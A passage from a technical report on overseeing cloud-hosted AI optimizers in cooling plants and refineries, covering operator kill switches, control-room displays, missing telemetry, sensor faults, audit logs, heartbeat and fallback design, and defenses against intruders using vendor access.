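Big West Oil, the Utah refinery, also uses its cloud copies of the optimizer's models to train operators. Legrande and McCloud describe exercises in which operators respond to changes in feed rate, cooling disruptions and limits on reflux, the liquid returned to a distillation column. Operators competed for the best economic result, and the refinery extended the training to other units. New operators had previously learned mainly by shadowing colleagues, so what they knew depended on whom they followed.

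This is useful practice, especially for a small refinery that could not easily afford a custom training simulator. But if the model is wrong about the plant, operators who train on it will learn the same error, and may then trust the optimizer when they should stop it. Some exercises should therefore use records of real upsets, or faults that the site's engineers add without telling the trainees.

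The site must be able to stop the optimizer without the vendor's help. This requires a switch in the local control system that still works when the internet link is down, the vendor's support line is busy and the site's cloud account has expired. CISA and its partners advise buyers to specify when AI features can be turned on or off, "with control given to the operator". In such guidance, "operator" often means the organization running the infrastructure, so the site still has to decide which of its people may use the switch. The site can test the switch by disconnecting the link during a quiet night shift and asking the person on duty to return the plant to its own rules without phoning anyone.

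Finally, people must be able to use the veto without being punished. South Dakota's utility regulator asked Xcel Energy why customers should receive a rebate if they could opt out. Xcel replied in *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) that it tracked opt-outs and could change the terms for customers who abused them, or remove those customers from the program. This is defensible for a program that pays people to reduce demand, but each opt-out puts the customer's rebate at slight risk.

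A plant can create the same pressure without intending to. If managers rank shifts by how many hours the optimizer stays on, operators will hesitate to turn it off, and contract fees for overrides can discourage managers from overriding it. Operators may also hesitate simply because they are unsure whether they have the authority. The operators at Yokkaichi phoned to ask for permission, which they would not have needed to do under a written rule that the person on duty may stop the optimizer first and explain later.

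## What the site sees of the optimizer and what the vendor sees of the site

An operator may have the authority to stop the optimizer but too little information to judge when to do so. The vendor also lacks some information. A plant like those in the Trane trials sends the optimizer more than 14,000 readings a day, but these may not show that a technician has opened a valve by hand.

### What the operator needs on the screen

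Luo and colleagues do not describe a control room display for the buildings' staff, so the best public comparison is Imubit's refinery software. The Imubit Operations Center shows the controller's status, its projected moves and its predictions. Imubit's *One model of your plant* also describes version control and an audit trail for every model. In the table, "Not public" means that Imubit has not publicly described the feature, though the product may well have it.

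| On the screen | What an operator uses it for | What Imubit documents |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the optimizer is in control | Knowing whose setpoints are in force | Controller status |
| Its next moves | Objecting before a move takes effect | Projected moves |
| The limit that is binding | Understanding why the optimizer goes no further, and which limit to change | Operators can change limits; a display of the binding one is not public |
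| Its prediction | Comparing what it predicted with what happened | Predicted trajectories |
| Its version | Linking a change in behavior to a change in the software | Version control; whether operators see the version is not public |
| The age of its data | Spotting an optimizer that is working from old readings | Not public |

The status should come from the local control system, because the vendor's software can be running without being in control. In the Trane trials, the optimizer began sending recommendations before anyone had enabled it, and the plant ignored them. A vendor's dashboard might have shown a healthy optimizer during that time. Imubit's *Physical AI that closes the loop on your plant* states that operators decide when the controller runs and can take over at any time, which Imubit's description of the Operations Center leaves unclear.

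The model version matters most when it changes often. In the Trane trials, the vendor retrained the model every day, so an operator who saw an odd choice on Tuesday was dealing with a different model from Monday's.

The age of the data is easy to overlook because a new message from the optimizer can be based on old readings. This happened in the trials whenever the optimizer filled a gap with an earlier value. Meanwhile, the operator's screen might show a live reading from another sensor nearby. A freshness check at the site gate would not detect the old readings, since it tests only the age of the message. The operator's screen should therefore show the age of the oldest reading the optimizer used.

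### Finding the limit that is binding

A limit is binding when it stops the optimizer from going further. Suppose the rooms feel warm and an operator wonders why the chilled water is at 45°F. Warmer water saves chiller power, so the optimizer may have let the temperature rise to a 45°F limit. In that case, lowering the limit to 44°F would make the water colder. But if the chillers are already at full capacity, lowering the limit would change nothing.

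Refinery staff have faced this problem for decades with model predictive control, a common kind of advanced process control that uses a model of the plant to coordinate many variables. *The MPC elucidator* (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002) found that tables of numbers spread over several screens did not effectively help operators monitor these controllers or diagnose their faults. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues) reports that static tables were still common almost twenty years later.

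The catalytic cracker at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia, for example, has a controller with more than 100 variables. For each one, the user needs to see the measurement, the controller's target, and the upper and lower limits, so there are over 400 lines to plot. *L1a Visualization Example*, a set of slides from the University of British Columbia, illustrates the result with an operator who calls to ask why the controller has cut production, and an engineer who does not know.

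In one real case at Burnaby, the controller cut the feed to the cracker because of trouble in a column far downstream. The controller had been adding steam to that column for several hours to keep the product within its limits. The extra steam raised the pressure difference across the column until the controller cut the feed to lower it. To find the cause, Elnawawi and colleagues first plotted which variables had reached or left their limits around the time of the cut, which narrowed 108 candidates to about 30. They then used the controller's model and their knowledge of the process to identify the cause.

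Designers can build some of this search into the display. *Building an Effective Operator Interface for Complex Apc Applications* describes an overview screen for ethylene plants that shows which section is limiting production. The screen's software looks for the part of the controller with more active limits than free adjustments, and the extra limit is the one holding back the feed. Commercial optimizers may offer something similar. Imubit lists a tabular view for operators, and its Operations Center has charts. Before buying, a refinery could show its operators a recorded feed cut and time how long they take to find the binding limit.

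### What explanations can and cannot add

A cooling optimizer like the one in the Trane trials could explain each choice simply and exactly. The screen could show that another choice would have used 15 kilowatts less but might have let the water reach 45.2°F, above the 45°F limit. Luo and colleagues do not describe such a display, although the software already calculates everything the display would need.

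Such an explanation would show the operator how the software reached its choice, but not whether its information about the plant was correct. If the supply temperature sensor were stuck at 44°F, the explanation would still include that reading as the water warmed up.

Imubit's "Why the model moved" chart shows how much each input contributed to a change in predicted product yield. A process engineer could use it to find a suspicious sensor, such as one whose reading suddenly accounts for most of the change. Imubit also describes the relationships in its models as causal. A site should test that claim on its own plant, because the early models in the Trane trials predicted energy use well even though the settings they were meant to choose had no effect on the predictions. The site can test the claim better by changing one setpoint within safe limits and comparing the response with the prediction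 than by reading the chart.

Imubit's customers can also connect a language model and ask about the plant in ordinary words. The language model passes the question to the process model, which always returns the same answer to the same inputs. Imubit keeps language models out of closed-loop control. But the language model writes the reply, and CISA and its partner agencies warn that such models can make up plausible answers, so an operator should be able to see the numbers the reply is based on. The agencies recommend exploring explanation tools, but consider it an open question whether these are adequate for industrial control.

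Research only partly supports showing people more information about the automation they use. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found the expected benefits when automation controlled individual components. A third experiment did not reproduce them for automation that took over whole procedures, which is probably closer to an optimizer choosing 12 settings at once. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed tests of a leading design model, mostly on military decision aids. More information sometimes improved performance, but its effects on workload and situational awareness were often weak or absent.

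*Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, is more favorable to transparency. It found that people used automation more accurately when they could see more of its workings, though letting them choose how much to see did not help further. Hiding automation altogether can be dangerous. Skraaning and colleagues discuss the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which an automatic flight-control function had been designed to stay invisible to pilots.

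The evidence favors a fixed screen with a few relevant facts over many optional explanations. Operators also learn from watching the optimizer's choices over time. According to Phaidra's *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck*, the company's cloud service can write setpoints directly to a building management system, but its demonstration at a chiller plant of the drug maker Merck was manual, to build the operators' confidence.

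### What telemetry leaves out

Telemetry is the stream of instrument measurements that the plant sends to the vendor. It leaves out much of what changes a plant's behavior, because that happens in workshops, on paper and over the phone.

Maintenance is the most common example. Cleaning a chiller's heat exchanger immediately cuts its power use, and a vendor who doesn't know about the cleaning could attribute the savings to a new version of the model. The site might then pay for savings its own maintenance crew produced.

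An open bypass can look like a bad sensor to the vendor. Suppose a technician opens a hand valve that lets some warm return water flow around the chiller and into the supply pipe. The water in that pipe will then be warmer than the water leaving the chiller. If the valve has no position sensor, the vendor sees only that two thermometers disagree and may conclude that one needs calibration. The optimizer would probably learn to set the chiller to produce colder water, which would waste energy once somebody closed the valve.

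Operators of predictive controllers sometimes temporarily tighten a limit because of a faulty instrument or an unusual operating condition. Elnawawi and colleagues, drawing on Guerlain and colleagues, explain that conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then nobody remembers to restore the old limit. The controller then has one less adjustment available and may reduce the plant's feed instead. The vendor can see the tighter limit in the data but not the reason for it. Each temporary limit should therefore be recorded with a reason, an owner and an end date.

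Spoken instructions may leave even less of a record. If a building manager phones to ask for colder water during a crowded event, the operator may override the optimizer for the evening. The vendor sees the override but not the reason for it, and could mistake a sensible response for distrust of the software.

A second case at Burnaby shows that even good data can fail to explain a controller's actions without local knowledge. The controller repeatedly lowered the temperature in the cracker's reactor over about 14 hours. It did this to maintain a minimum pressure difference that keeps oil vapor from flowing backward into the regenerator, where it could explode. The adjustment it would normally have used was already at its limit, so it used the next cheapest one. The data showed which limits were active, but Elnawawi and colleagues learned from the plant's engineers that an upset in the catalyst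 flow had made the higher pressure difference necessary.

Phaidra's *Prepare your DE Systems for AI Integration* (2023) advises sites to write down their unwritten knowledge, keep a central ledger of events in the plant and calibrate sensors more often. The ledger probably costs the least. Each entry should record the time, the equipment and what changed. If planned work could affect control, the vendor should receive the entry before the work starts.

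The site doesn't have to send the vendor all its data. CISA and its partners advise against sharing sensitive data with AI models hosted by outsiders, and they single out network diagrams, equipment lists and operating sequences as having lasting value to attackers. Even ordinary pressure and flow readings can reveal how a company operates, and a model trained on them may retain that information for longer than the site expects. If a technician corrects a chiller's temperature sensor by 2°F at 10:15, for example, the vendor needs to know about the correction but doesn't need a network diagram.

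### Writing down limits that people know by experience

The hardest information for a site to send is what its staff know but have never needed to state. In the Trane trials, this was the facility managers' sense of which situations were acceptable.

The developers worked with Trane and the facility managers to turn that knowledge into the list of 59 limits on settings and 24 on measurements. Many were simple, but one temperature limit used several nested minimum and maximum functions.

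That formula has the form of a sliding limit. Luo and colleagues do not identify its variables, so this example uses invented numbers and assumes that the limit allows warmer water in mild weather. The base temperature is 50°F when it is 60°F or cooler outside, falls steadily to 44°F when it is 80°F outside, and stays there in hotter weather. The limit is 3°F above the base, but never more than 52°F. On a 70°F day, the base is 47°F and the limit is 50°F. On an 80°F day, the limit is 47°F. An experienced manager might express this rule as "the water can run a bit warm when it's mild", and someone would then have to work out its six numbers.

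Limits that are each reasonable can conflict. Suppose a manager requires at least two pumps to run, so that one can fail safely, and an engineer requires at least 1,800 gallons a minute through each running pump. During a repair, a third person caps the total flow at 3,000 gallons a minute. Two pumps need at least 3,600, so no setting satisfies all three rules. When such a conflict left the optimizer in the trials with no permitted action, control went back to Trane's fixed rules. The developers then traced which limits conflicted and worked out with Trane and the managers which ones the plant needed.

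A conflict stops the optimizer, so someone notices, but a limit that is too tight only reduces the savings. The developers found several such limits by regularly comparing the optimizer's choices with those of the old rules, which had sometimes used settings that the list forbade.

Neither method finds a limit that is missing or too loose. If the old rules never came near a dangerous setting, their records contain nothing to compare, and the optimizer will treat the setting as permitted. Because the managers are good at judging particular situations, the vendor could show them a few hundred combinations that the optimizer would choose, including unusual ones, and ask which they would refuse before closing the loop. Each refusal would point to a missing limit. Luo and colleagues did not do this, but they list better use of direct human feedback as future work.

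### Readings that are wrong

Even a complete list of limits depends on accurate readings. When the developers examined the first building's data with Trane and the facility manager, they found missing values, physically impossible values, sudden jumps, and sensors stuck on one reading. They recalculated some of the bad values or inferred them from other measurements, and dropped the rest from the training data.

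Some sensors also used different units from the limits. If a sensor reports 7.2°C and the limit is 45 because somebody meant Fahrenheit, the water can never appear too warm, so the limit has no effect and no alarm sounds. If the sensor reports 45°F and the limit is 7.2, the water always appears far too warm and the optimizer may have no permitted action, which is inconvenient but makes the mistake much easier to find.

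Automatic checks caught many faults while the optimizer was running. The developers discovered others only by watching its performance closely, or because the plant had removed it from control. A stuck sensor is particularly hard to detect when it sticks at a normal value, because the reading passes a range check and a steady 44°F can look like excellent control. Comparing the reading with a second sensor's, or checking whether it varies at all, works better.

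Imubit tells customers that gaps, outages and noisy readings are normal, and that its engineers will screen and clean the data. This saves the site work, but someone outside the plant then decides which readings are errors. A brief pressure spike may be electrical noise or a real upset that the model should learn to avoid. The site's engineers should receive a list of what the vendor removed or replaced, and check the entries that coincide with known incidents.

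### The technician who fixes a sensor

In the Trane trials, the optimizer learned to compensate for a chiller sensor that read 2°F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. Correcting the chiller's sensor would make that compensation wrong.

The first two rows of the table come from Luo and colleagues. The last two are an inference, not a reported incident, and assume that the pipe sensor is accurate.

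| Stage | Chiller setpoint | Water in the supply pipe | Against the 45°F limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported: setpoint at the limit | 45°F | 43°F | Met, but colder than necessary |
| Reported: optimizer compensates | 47°F | 45°F | Just met |
| Inferred: site corrects the chiller sensor and does not tell the vendor | 47°F | 47°F | 2°F too warm |
| Inferred: model adapts | 45°F | 45°F | Just met |

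The technician has done the job well, and the optimizer has sent this setpoint many times before, so neither the work nor the setpoint looks like a mistake.

Daily retraining may not correct the model quickly. Luo and colleagues retrained each day on all the data collected so far, and they estimated that a month's data is about 10,000 examples. After one month, a day of new readings adds about 300 examples, or 3% of the total. After a week, the new readings make up about 17%. The model could adapt faster if its inputs include both sensors, since it might recognize the new relationship between them.

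Other checks would probably act before the model adapted. The pipe sensor would show 47°F, and a serious enough violation would eject the optimizer. These checks would contain the problem but not fix it. The vendor's engineers would see an optimizer that had worked for months suddenly fail, and might spend days searching their software for a fault. If Trane switched it back on in the meantime, the problem could recur.

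A ledger entry would prevent most of this trouble. The vendor could then subtract 2°F from the chiller sensor's old readings and the chiller's old setpoints, since a past setpoint of 47°F now corresponds to 45°F. Months of records would stay useful, and the optimizer could start with the right relationship.

Even without a notice, the vendor can detect the change afterward. When only one chiller is running, its sensor and the pipe sensor measure nearly the same water, so a plot of one sensor's readings against the other's should form a straight line. Small differences are normal because the sensors sit in slightly different places. Luo and colleagues found a large jump in such a plot after someone recalibrated the chiller sensors.

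This plot cannot show which sensor was wrong, and Luo and colleagues do not say. If the pipe sensor had read 2°F low, the optimizer's 47°F setpoint would have been producing 47°F water while the records showed it meeting the 45°F limit. Some of the energy savings would then have come from delivering warmer water than the site had agreed to. The vendor cannot settle this remotely, so someone at the plant would have to check the water temperature with an accurate thermometer.

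### Logs the site can use without the vendor

An operator needs to understand the optimizer while it is running, and an investigator needs to find out later what happened and why. Skraaning and colleagues call these needs comprehensibility and traceability. A clear screen does little for traceability unless the system also keeps a record.

CISA and its partners advise owners to log AI decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. If the optimizer writes to the BMS through a shared operator account and raises the water temperature at 2:05, the change will be logged under "operator", and the person on shift may get the blame. The vendor's engineers need their own accounts too, so that setpoints they send by hand are not mistaken for the optimizer's.

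The agencies' example of an audit trail contains timestamps, inputs and outputs. They wrote it for a system that only reads plant data and recommends maintenance. An audit trail for an optimizer that writes setpoints also needs the model version, the limits in force, the value the BMS actually applied and a mark on any reading the software filled in.

A full log of every optimizer cycle takes little storage. In the Trane trials, each cycle involved 50 readings, 12 settings and 25 predictions. Recording all 87 numbers every five minutes gives about 9 million numbers a year, which take up less than 100 megabytes at eight bytes each. The predictions are worth keeping because the site can compare them with what happened, even if it has no copy of the model.

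The clocks also have to be synchronized. If the vendor's clock runs five minutes ahead of the BMS clock, an investigator could match each result with the wrong set of setpoints. The optimizer would then appear to respond late, and changes it caused would appear to start before it acted.

An investigator may want to replay a decision by giving the same inputs to the same model. This is possible in principle with Imubit's controller, which always gives the same move for the same inputs. The optimizer in the Trane trials would be harder to replay because it drew some candidate settings at random and made a random choice in cycles when it was exploring. Its log would therefore also need the starting value of its random number generator.

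CISA and its partners advise owners to know where their training data is and keep it within their control. They do not specifically ask for the site to hold its own copy of the log, but doing so is a sensible extension of that advice. Whatever rights the contract gives the site over its data, a request to the vendor can take days, and the vendor has an interest in the outcome of an incident investigation. The BMS should therefore record each incoming setpoint itself, and the vendor should send the optimizer's inputs and predictions to the site as they arise.

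The agencies also want vendors to tell customers if they find signs that an AI system can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. With its own log, the site could then search past months for the same conditions and check whether the fault had already affected its plant. Someone has to be responsible for this search, because a log doesn't protect a plant if nobody reads it, just as warnings didn't protect Google's quota system when nobody heeded them. A good way to rehearse is to pick an ordinary hour from the previous month and have a site engineer explain every setpoint change in it using only the site's copy of the log.

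## What happens when the connection fails or an intruder uses it

Setpoints, sensor readings and the vendor's logs all depend on the connection between the plant and the cloud. If it fails, the chillers keep running because their own control loops do not need it. The danger grows gradually, as the plant keeps holding targets that nobody is updating. Anyone who breaks into the vendor's systems could also use the connection to reach the plant.

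### How a site can lose the optimizer

The simplest failure is that the cloud stops receiving readings. The software that Luo and colleagues used filled short gaps with older values from a look-back period, whose length is not public. With a look-back period of 15 minutes, the optimizer could send three sets of targets based on the same old reading. Reusing an old outdoor temperature does little harm because the temperature changes slowly, but reusing an old cooling load is riskier, so each kind of measurement needs its own look-back period.

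Stale readings are harder to notice than missing ones. A gateway that has lost contact with the BMS may keep resending the last values it received, each time with a new timestamp. The optimizer then chooses settings based on old values that look current. To prevent this, the BMS should timestamp each reading at the time of measurement, and the gateway should pass on that timestamp unchanged.

A command can also arrive late. CISA and its partner agencies warn that AI systems may not meet the strict timing that some industrial equipment needs, and that cloud connections can add delay. When commands go out every five minutes, a short delay matters little, but messages that arrive out of order can cause harm. If the 10:01 message arrives at 10:07, after the 10:06 message, a BMS that applies whatever came last would replace new setpoints with old ones. If the optimizer numbers its messages, the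 BMS can discard any older than the one in force.

When the cloud service stops, the BMS receives nothing from it and at first cannot distinguish a crashed optimizer from a broken link or a delayed message.

The optimizer can also be running and connected but find no setting it is allowed to choose. In the Trane trials, conflicting limits sometimes caused this. Unusual weather could also cause it by widening the margin that the software added for uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the best candidate has a predicted peak of 44.6°F. Adding an uncertainty of 0.3°F gives 44.9°F, so the candidate passes. On a day hotter than any in the training data, the uncertainty might be 0.6°F, and the same candidate would fail at 45.2°F. An optimizer built this way may well have no allowed setting on the days that are hardest for the plant, so the local rules have to be good enough for those days.

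### Heartbeats, expiry times and smooth transfer

A heartbeat is a short message that a system sends at fixed intervals to show it is still working. The receiver waits for a set time, called the timeout, before treating the sender as lost. If the optimizer sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds and the BMS allows three misses, the BMS detects a failure within about 90 seconds.

A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running. If a separate program sends it, heartbeats can continue long after the optimizer has frozen. Each heartbeat should therefore include the time of the optimizer's last completed calculation and the age of the readings it used. The plant should also send heartbeats to the cloud. Otherwise, the vendor may not notice a broken link, and the optimizer may learn from plant data as if the plant had received its setpoints.

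An expiry time limits how long a setpoint stays valid after the BMS accepts it, whereas the site gate's freshness check tests a message's age only on arrival. The BMS counts down on its own clock and drops the setpoint if no new one replaces it in time. This needs nothing from the cloud and works even if heartbeats keep arriving but setpoints do not.

Once a setpoint expires, the local rules take over, and their targets may be far from the optimizer's. If the optimizer was holding the chilled water at 48°F and the local target is 44°F, a sudden switch could drive the chiller to full power and start a second one that the building does not need. The BMS can avoid this by lowering the setpoint from 48°F to 44°F in steps. Many controllers also add up past errors, and one that kept adding while another controller ran the equipment would make a large, sudden change when it took over. Engineers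 prevent this by making the idle controller track the output in use.

At half a degree every five minutes, the move from 48°F to 44°F takes 40 minutes. The BMS should make urgent changes, such as starting another chiller, immediately rather than gradually.

### A sudden rise in cooling load

The choice between holding the last setpoint and returning to local rules matters most when conditions change just after the link fails. In an invented example, one 500-ton chiller is carrying a 400-ton load. The chilled water loop holds 20,000 gallons at 45°F, and the water must stay below 50°F. The optimizer, not the BMS, decides how many chillers run.

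The optimizer reads the plant at 10:00 and sends its settings at 10:01. The link fails just after 10:02. At 10:03, the load jumps to 700 tons, perhaps because a server hall has started a large computing job. The running chiller falls 200 tons short, which leaves 40,000 Btu of heat in the water every minute. One Btu warms a pound of water by 1°F, and the loop holds about 167,000 pounds, so the water warms by about 0.24°F a minute. A second chiller would stop the rise, but it takes five minutes to start.

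| Design | When something calls for the second chiller | When it is running | Highest water temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link works and the optimizer responds | 10:06 | 10:11 | 46.9°F |
| The link fails; the BMS returns to local rules after three missed heartbeats | 10:03:30 | 10:08:30 | 46.3°F |
| The link fails; setpoints expire after 12 minutes | 10:13 | 10:18 | 48.6°F |
| The link fails; the BMS holds the last setpoints | Only when a person steps in | – | Passes 50°F at about 10:24 |

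Holding the last setpoints is clearly the worst design in this example. With heartbeats, the plant does slightly better than it would with a working link, because the BMS monitors the load continuously while the optimizer checks it every five minutes. A site can have this advantage all the time by letting the BMS start a chiller whenever the water gets too warm, whichever system is choosing the setpoints. The example simplifies the physics. In a real building, the cooling coils would absorb less heat as the water warmed, so the water would warm more slowly and the rooms would start to warm too.

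Holding is still the right response to a short gap. The Trane trials allowed two hours for the plant to settle after each handover. If a plant needed that long and the BMS fell back for six two-minute gaps a day, the plant could spend 12 hours a day settling. A well-designed BMS holds briefly, falls back if the gap continues, and lets the optimizer resume only after the link has been stable for a while.

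A refinery column often has no complete set of local rules for choosing good targets. When the column's optimizer drops out, the basic control loops normally hold their last setpoints and the operators take over. This can work well, but only if an alarm alerts the operators that they now have to manage the targets.

### What Google and the Trane trials used

Google's fallback was the on-site rules that ran the cooling before AI control. Gamble and Gao list constant communication between the cloud and the plant and smooth transfer during failovers among the safety mechanisms. They do not define the "neutral state" that followed a broken safety limit. It could mean the on-site rules or a fixed set of cautious setpoints. Google has also not published its heartbeat interval, its timeout or how long a transfer took, so outsiders cannot judge how well the system would have handled a case like the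 one above.

Luo and colleagues report that the plant automatically returned to Trane's fixed rules when the optimizer either broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or produced no settings because of a software fault or conflicting limits.

The limit trigger acts only after a measurement has passed its limit, so it shortens violations but does not prevent them. The tolerance is not public. It must be loose enough that trivial violations don't eject the optimizer, but tight enough that real problems do. It is also unclear whether these checks ran in the cloud or in the BMS. A check that runs only in the cloud stops working when the cloud does, so the site needs its own copy.

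The published triggers do not include lost connections or stale data, although the BMS may have handled them in some other way. It is also unclear whether a person had to restart the optimizer after an automatic ejection, as Trane did after a manual one. A site should probably require a person to restart it after a limit is broken. After a short network fault, it is reasonable to let the optimizer resume automatically, because nothing suggests that it was at fault.

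Researchers have also tried running the fast control loops from the cloud. Hegazy and Hefeeda, in *Industrial Automation as a Cloud Service* (2015), put feedback controllers on commercial cloud servers to run a physical model of a solar power plant. When one controller failed, another took over with no noticeable effect on the model. In a second test, on an emulated industrial process with large added delays, the cloud controllers performed about as well as local ones. However, spare controllers in the cloud cannot help if the plant loses its own connection.

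### One outage at many plants

A single fault in a vendor's cloud can disable the optimizer at many sites at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose 100 sites each lose their optimizer 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, on average one site is without its optimizer at any moment. If every failure comes from the shared cloud, all 100 sites lose their optimizers together 1% of the time, and no site is affected the rest of the time.

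The average downtime is the same, but the vendor's ability to help is very different. If ten support engineers spend half an hour on each site, the last sites wait nearly five hours. A fallback that needs a phone call to the vendor is therefore likely to fail when many customers need it at once.

During such an outage, the site's operators need to know whether to wait or to plan for days without the optimizer. CISA's *Communicating Under Pressure* (2026) says service providers should tell customers what they know, what they are still investigating and when the next update will come, without marketing language. Providers should also give customers a root cause analysis. This analysis can help operators judge whether the same fault could recur, and help the vendor's engineers decide which records to leave out of the optimizer's training data.

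An attack on a shared connection can cut off many machines at once. On February 24, 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of about 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating because each had its own automatic controls. Restoring the connections took weeks because technicians had to replace many of the modems. A plant with good local rules could likewise keep running through a long outage, though without remote diagnosis.

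Public accounts of the large cloud outages of 2025 and 2026 contain little about building or plant control. In one household example, part of Amazon's cloud failed on October 20, 2025, and some owners of Eight Sleep's heated and cooled mattress covers could not change the temperature of their beds because the covers had no local fallback. The company later added Bluetooth control, which works without the internet.

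### Keeping the fallback in working order

Operators get little practice running a plant without its optimizer when the optimizer is reliable. If it is in control 99% of the time, the plant runs on its local rules for only about 88 hours a year. Split evenly, that gives each of four shift crews about 22 hours, and some crews might never run the plant on those rules on a hot day.

The rules also go out of date. Someone may replace a pump or change a valve without updating rules that hardly ever run. This was not a problem in the Trane trials because the plant returned to the fixed rules every other day, but a commercial customer who wants the savings has no reason to alternate.

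Running on local rules for one day a month would test the rules regularly and keep the operators in practice. For the 400-kilowatt plant described earlier, each test day would cost about $114 in lost savings, for a total of about $1,400 a year. The site would also get regular data for checking how much the optimizer saves. Some of these days should fall in hot weather, with extra staff present, because a test in mild weather shows little about how the rules would work in the hardest conditions.

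*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with agencies from six other countries, says that before connecting a plant, its owner should establish what would happen if the link failed and whether staff have a tested procedure for running manually. CISA and its partners add that owners should set performance thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and that their incident plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies advise asking vendors whether a product can run on the premises, as Imubit's controllers do, or without constant access to the vendor's cloud.

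### An intruder with the vendor's access

An intruder who takes over a vendor's account at a plant can do whatever the vendor can do there, and one who takes over the vendor's cloud may be able to do the same at every customer's plant.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US agencies, describes attackers who have used compromised software updates from trusted vendors and the unrestricted remote access that plants gave vendors. "Zero trust" means that being inside the network is not enough to give a user or device access. Attackers also often use a system's own tools and ordinary commands, which makes their activity hard to distinguish from normal use.

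Viasat's account of the 2022 attack fits this pattern. The intruder entered through a misconfigured remote access device, reached the part of the network used for management, and sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to function.

An intruder using a remote optimizer would be unusually hard to notice, because the BMS often receives new settings and the operators are used to choices they would not have made themselves. The site gate limits the range and rate of change of each command, but an intruder who stays within those limits could still waste energy, wear out equipment or slowly warm a server hall. An intruder could also send false heartbeats to stop the plant from falling back when it should.

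If the vendor digitally signed setpoints and heartbeats, the plant could reject messages from anyone without the vendor's signing key. CISA considers signing generally safer than full encryption inside a plant's network, partly because an expired certificate need not stop communication. For data entering or leaving the control network, CISA requires encryption as well. The site then has to track expiry dates, because an expired certificate could disconnect the optimizer.

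Moving more of the control system into the cloud increases what an intruder could reach. In 2024, the NCSC published guidance for organizations considering cloud hosting for SCADA, the software operators use to supervise and control equipment over a wide area. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Security Guidance For Cloud-Hosted SCADA*, organizations should first check whether they have the right skills, whether their existing technology is suitable, and how sharing services with others would affect security. A site that buys a remote optimizer because it has few specialists may have the most trouble with the skills check.

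### Limiting what the connection can do

Each common defense stops some kinds of misuse and leaves others possible.

| Defense | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Connections that only the plant can open | Outsiders connecting directly to the plant | A harmful setpoint in a reply from the vendor's cloud |
| Brokered, temporary access for vendor engineers | Permanent access to plant equipment | Misuse during an approved session |
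| Separate credentials for each site | Using one site's stolen credentials at another | Misuse by an intruder who controls the vendor's central systems |
| Permission to write only certain settings | Changes to limits, alarms and programs | Harmful values for the permitted settings |
| Isolation | Any further commands over the connection | Damage already done |

The NCSC recommends that every connection start from inside the plant's network. For an optimizer, a gateway at the plant would send out the readings and then request the next setpoints from the cloud. The vendor would need no standing inbound access, and nobody outside could open a connection to the plant. However, an intruder in the vendor's cloud could still choose the setpoints sent in reply.

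A data diode, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, gives stronger protection. It suits a product that only reads plant data, but it cannot carry setpoints back to the plant. NCSC advises against combining two diodes, one for each direction, with ordinary software that processes incoming messages, because that software may have weaknesses. For two-way traffic, NCSC describes more elaborate systems in which hardware checks the structure of each message. This check suits an optimizer's messages, because a dozen numbers in a fixed format leave little room for hidden content.

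This official guidance is hard to apply to closed-loop optimizers. CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the plant for an AI system to use, but say little about how setpoints should come back. NCSC advises against giving monitoring and analytics systems direct control over equipment. It presents its principles as goals rather than minimum requirements, so a site can still choose closed loop. A site that does so should treat the optimizer as part of its control system and protect it accordingly, even if the vendor sells it as analytics.

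The vendor's engineers need a route separate from the optimizer's. In a brokered connection, they log in to an intermediate computer in a buffer network, which relays their session to the plant. CISA recommends requiring more than a password for this login and recording the session. The site can also keep the route closed except when it has work for the engineers. If the route is open for two hours a month, an intruder with a stolen login can use it for 24 hours a year instead of 8,760. Emergency access has to remain possible, and NCSC advises that any use of an emergency account set off the highest level of security alarm.

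Separate credentials for each site help most when a thief takes them from one plant or one technician's laptop, and less if the vendor keeps them all in one place. A buyer should ask how the vendor stores them and whether one employee's account can reach all customers.

CISA also describes permissions for individual data points, which would let a site tightly restrict the optimizer's account. The account could read the optimizer's inputs and write its setpoints. Only the site's engineers could change the gate's limits, the expiry time or the switch that enables AI control, preferably from a computer inside the plant. This restriction also protects the plant from the vendor's mistakes, including a faulty update.

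### Cutting the vendor off

If a vendor reports a break-in, its customers may have to disconnect before anyone knows what the intruder did. On a plant network with few internal barriers, the only option may be to cut every outside connection. NCSC notes that a better-divided network lets the site revoke the compromised vendor's access and leave the others connected. If measurements leave through a data diode, they can keep flowing while everything else is disconnected, so specialists elsewhere can still monitor the plant.

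Governments now ask operators of essential services to prepare for much longer isolation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) calls for operators to be able to keep critical services running for three months with vital control systems cut off from the internet and other networks. iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reports that the revised advice keeps the three-month target. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems*, operators first identify their critical systems and customers and group systems by how critical and trusted they are. They then map the connections and possible isolation points, and build effective separation at those points.

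At $114 a day, the 400-kilowatt cooling plant would lose only about $10,000 in energy savings over three months without the optimizer. The change of season is a bigger concern, because a site that disconnects in April would still be running on its local rules in July. Software licenses that must be checked against an internet server can also cause trouble. CISA recommends keeping licensed engineering software for all critical equipment on site, so that staff can restore a controller quickly.

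Isolation would also affect support. NCSC advises checking whether contracts allow a switch from remote help to in-person visits. If the vendor's own systems were the reason for the isolation, many customers would ask for visits in the same week, so a site could not count on getting one soon.

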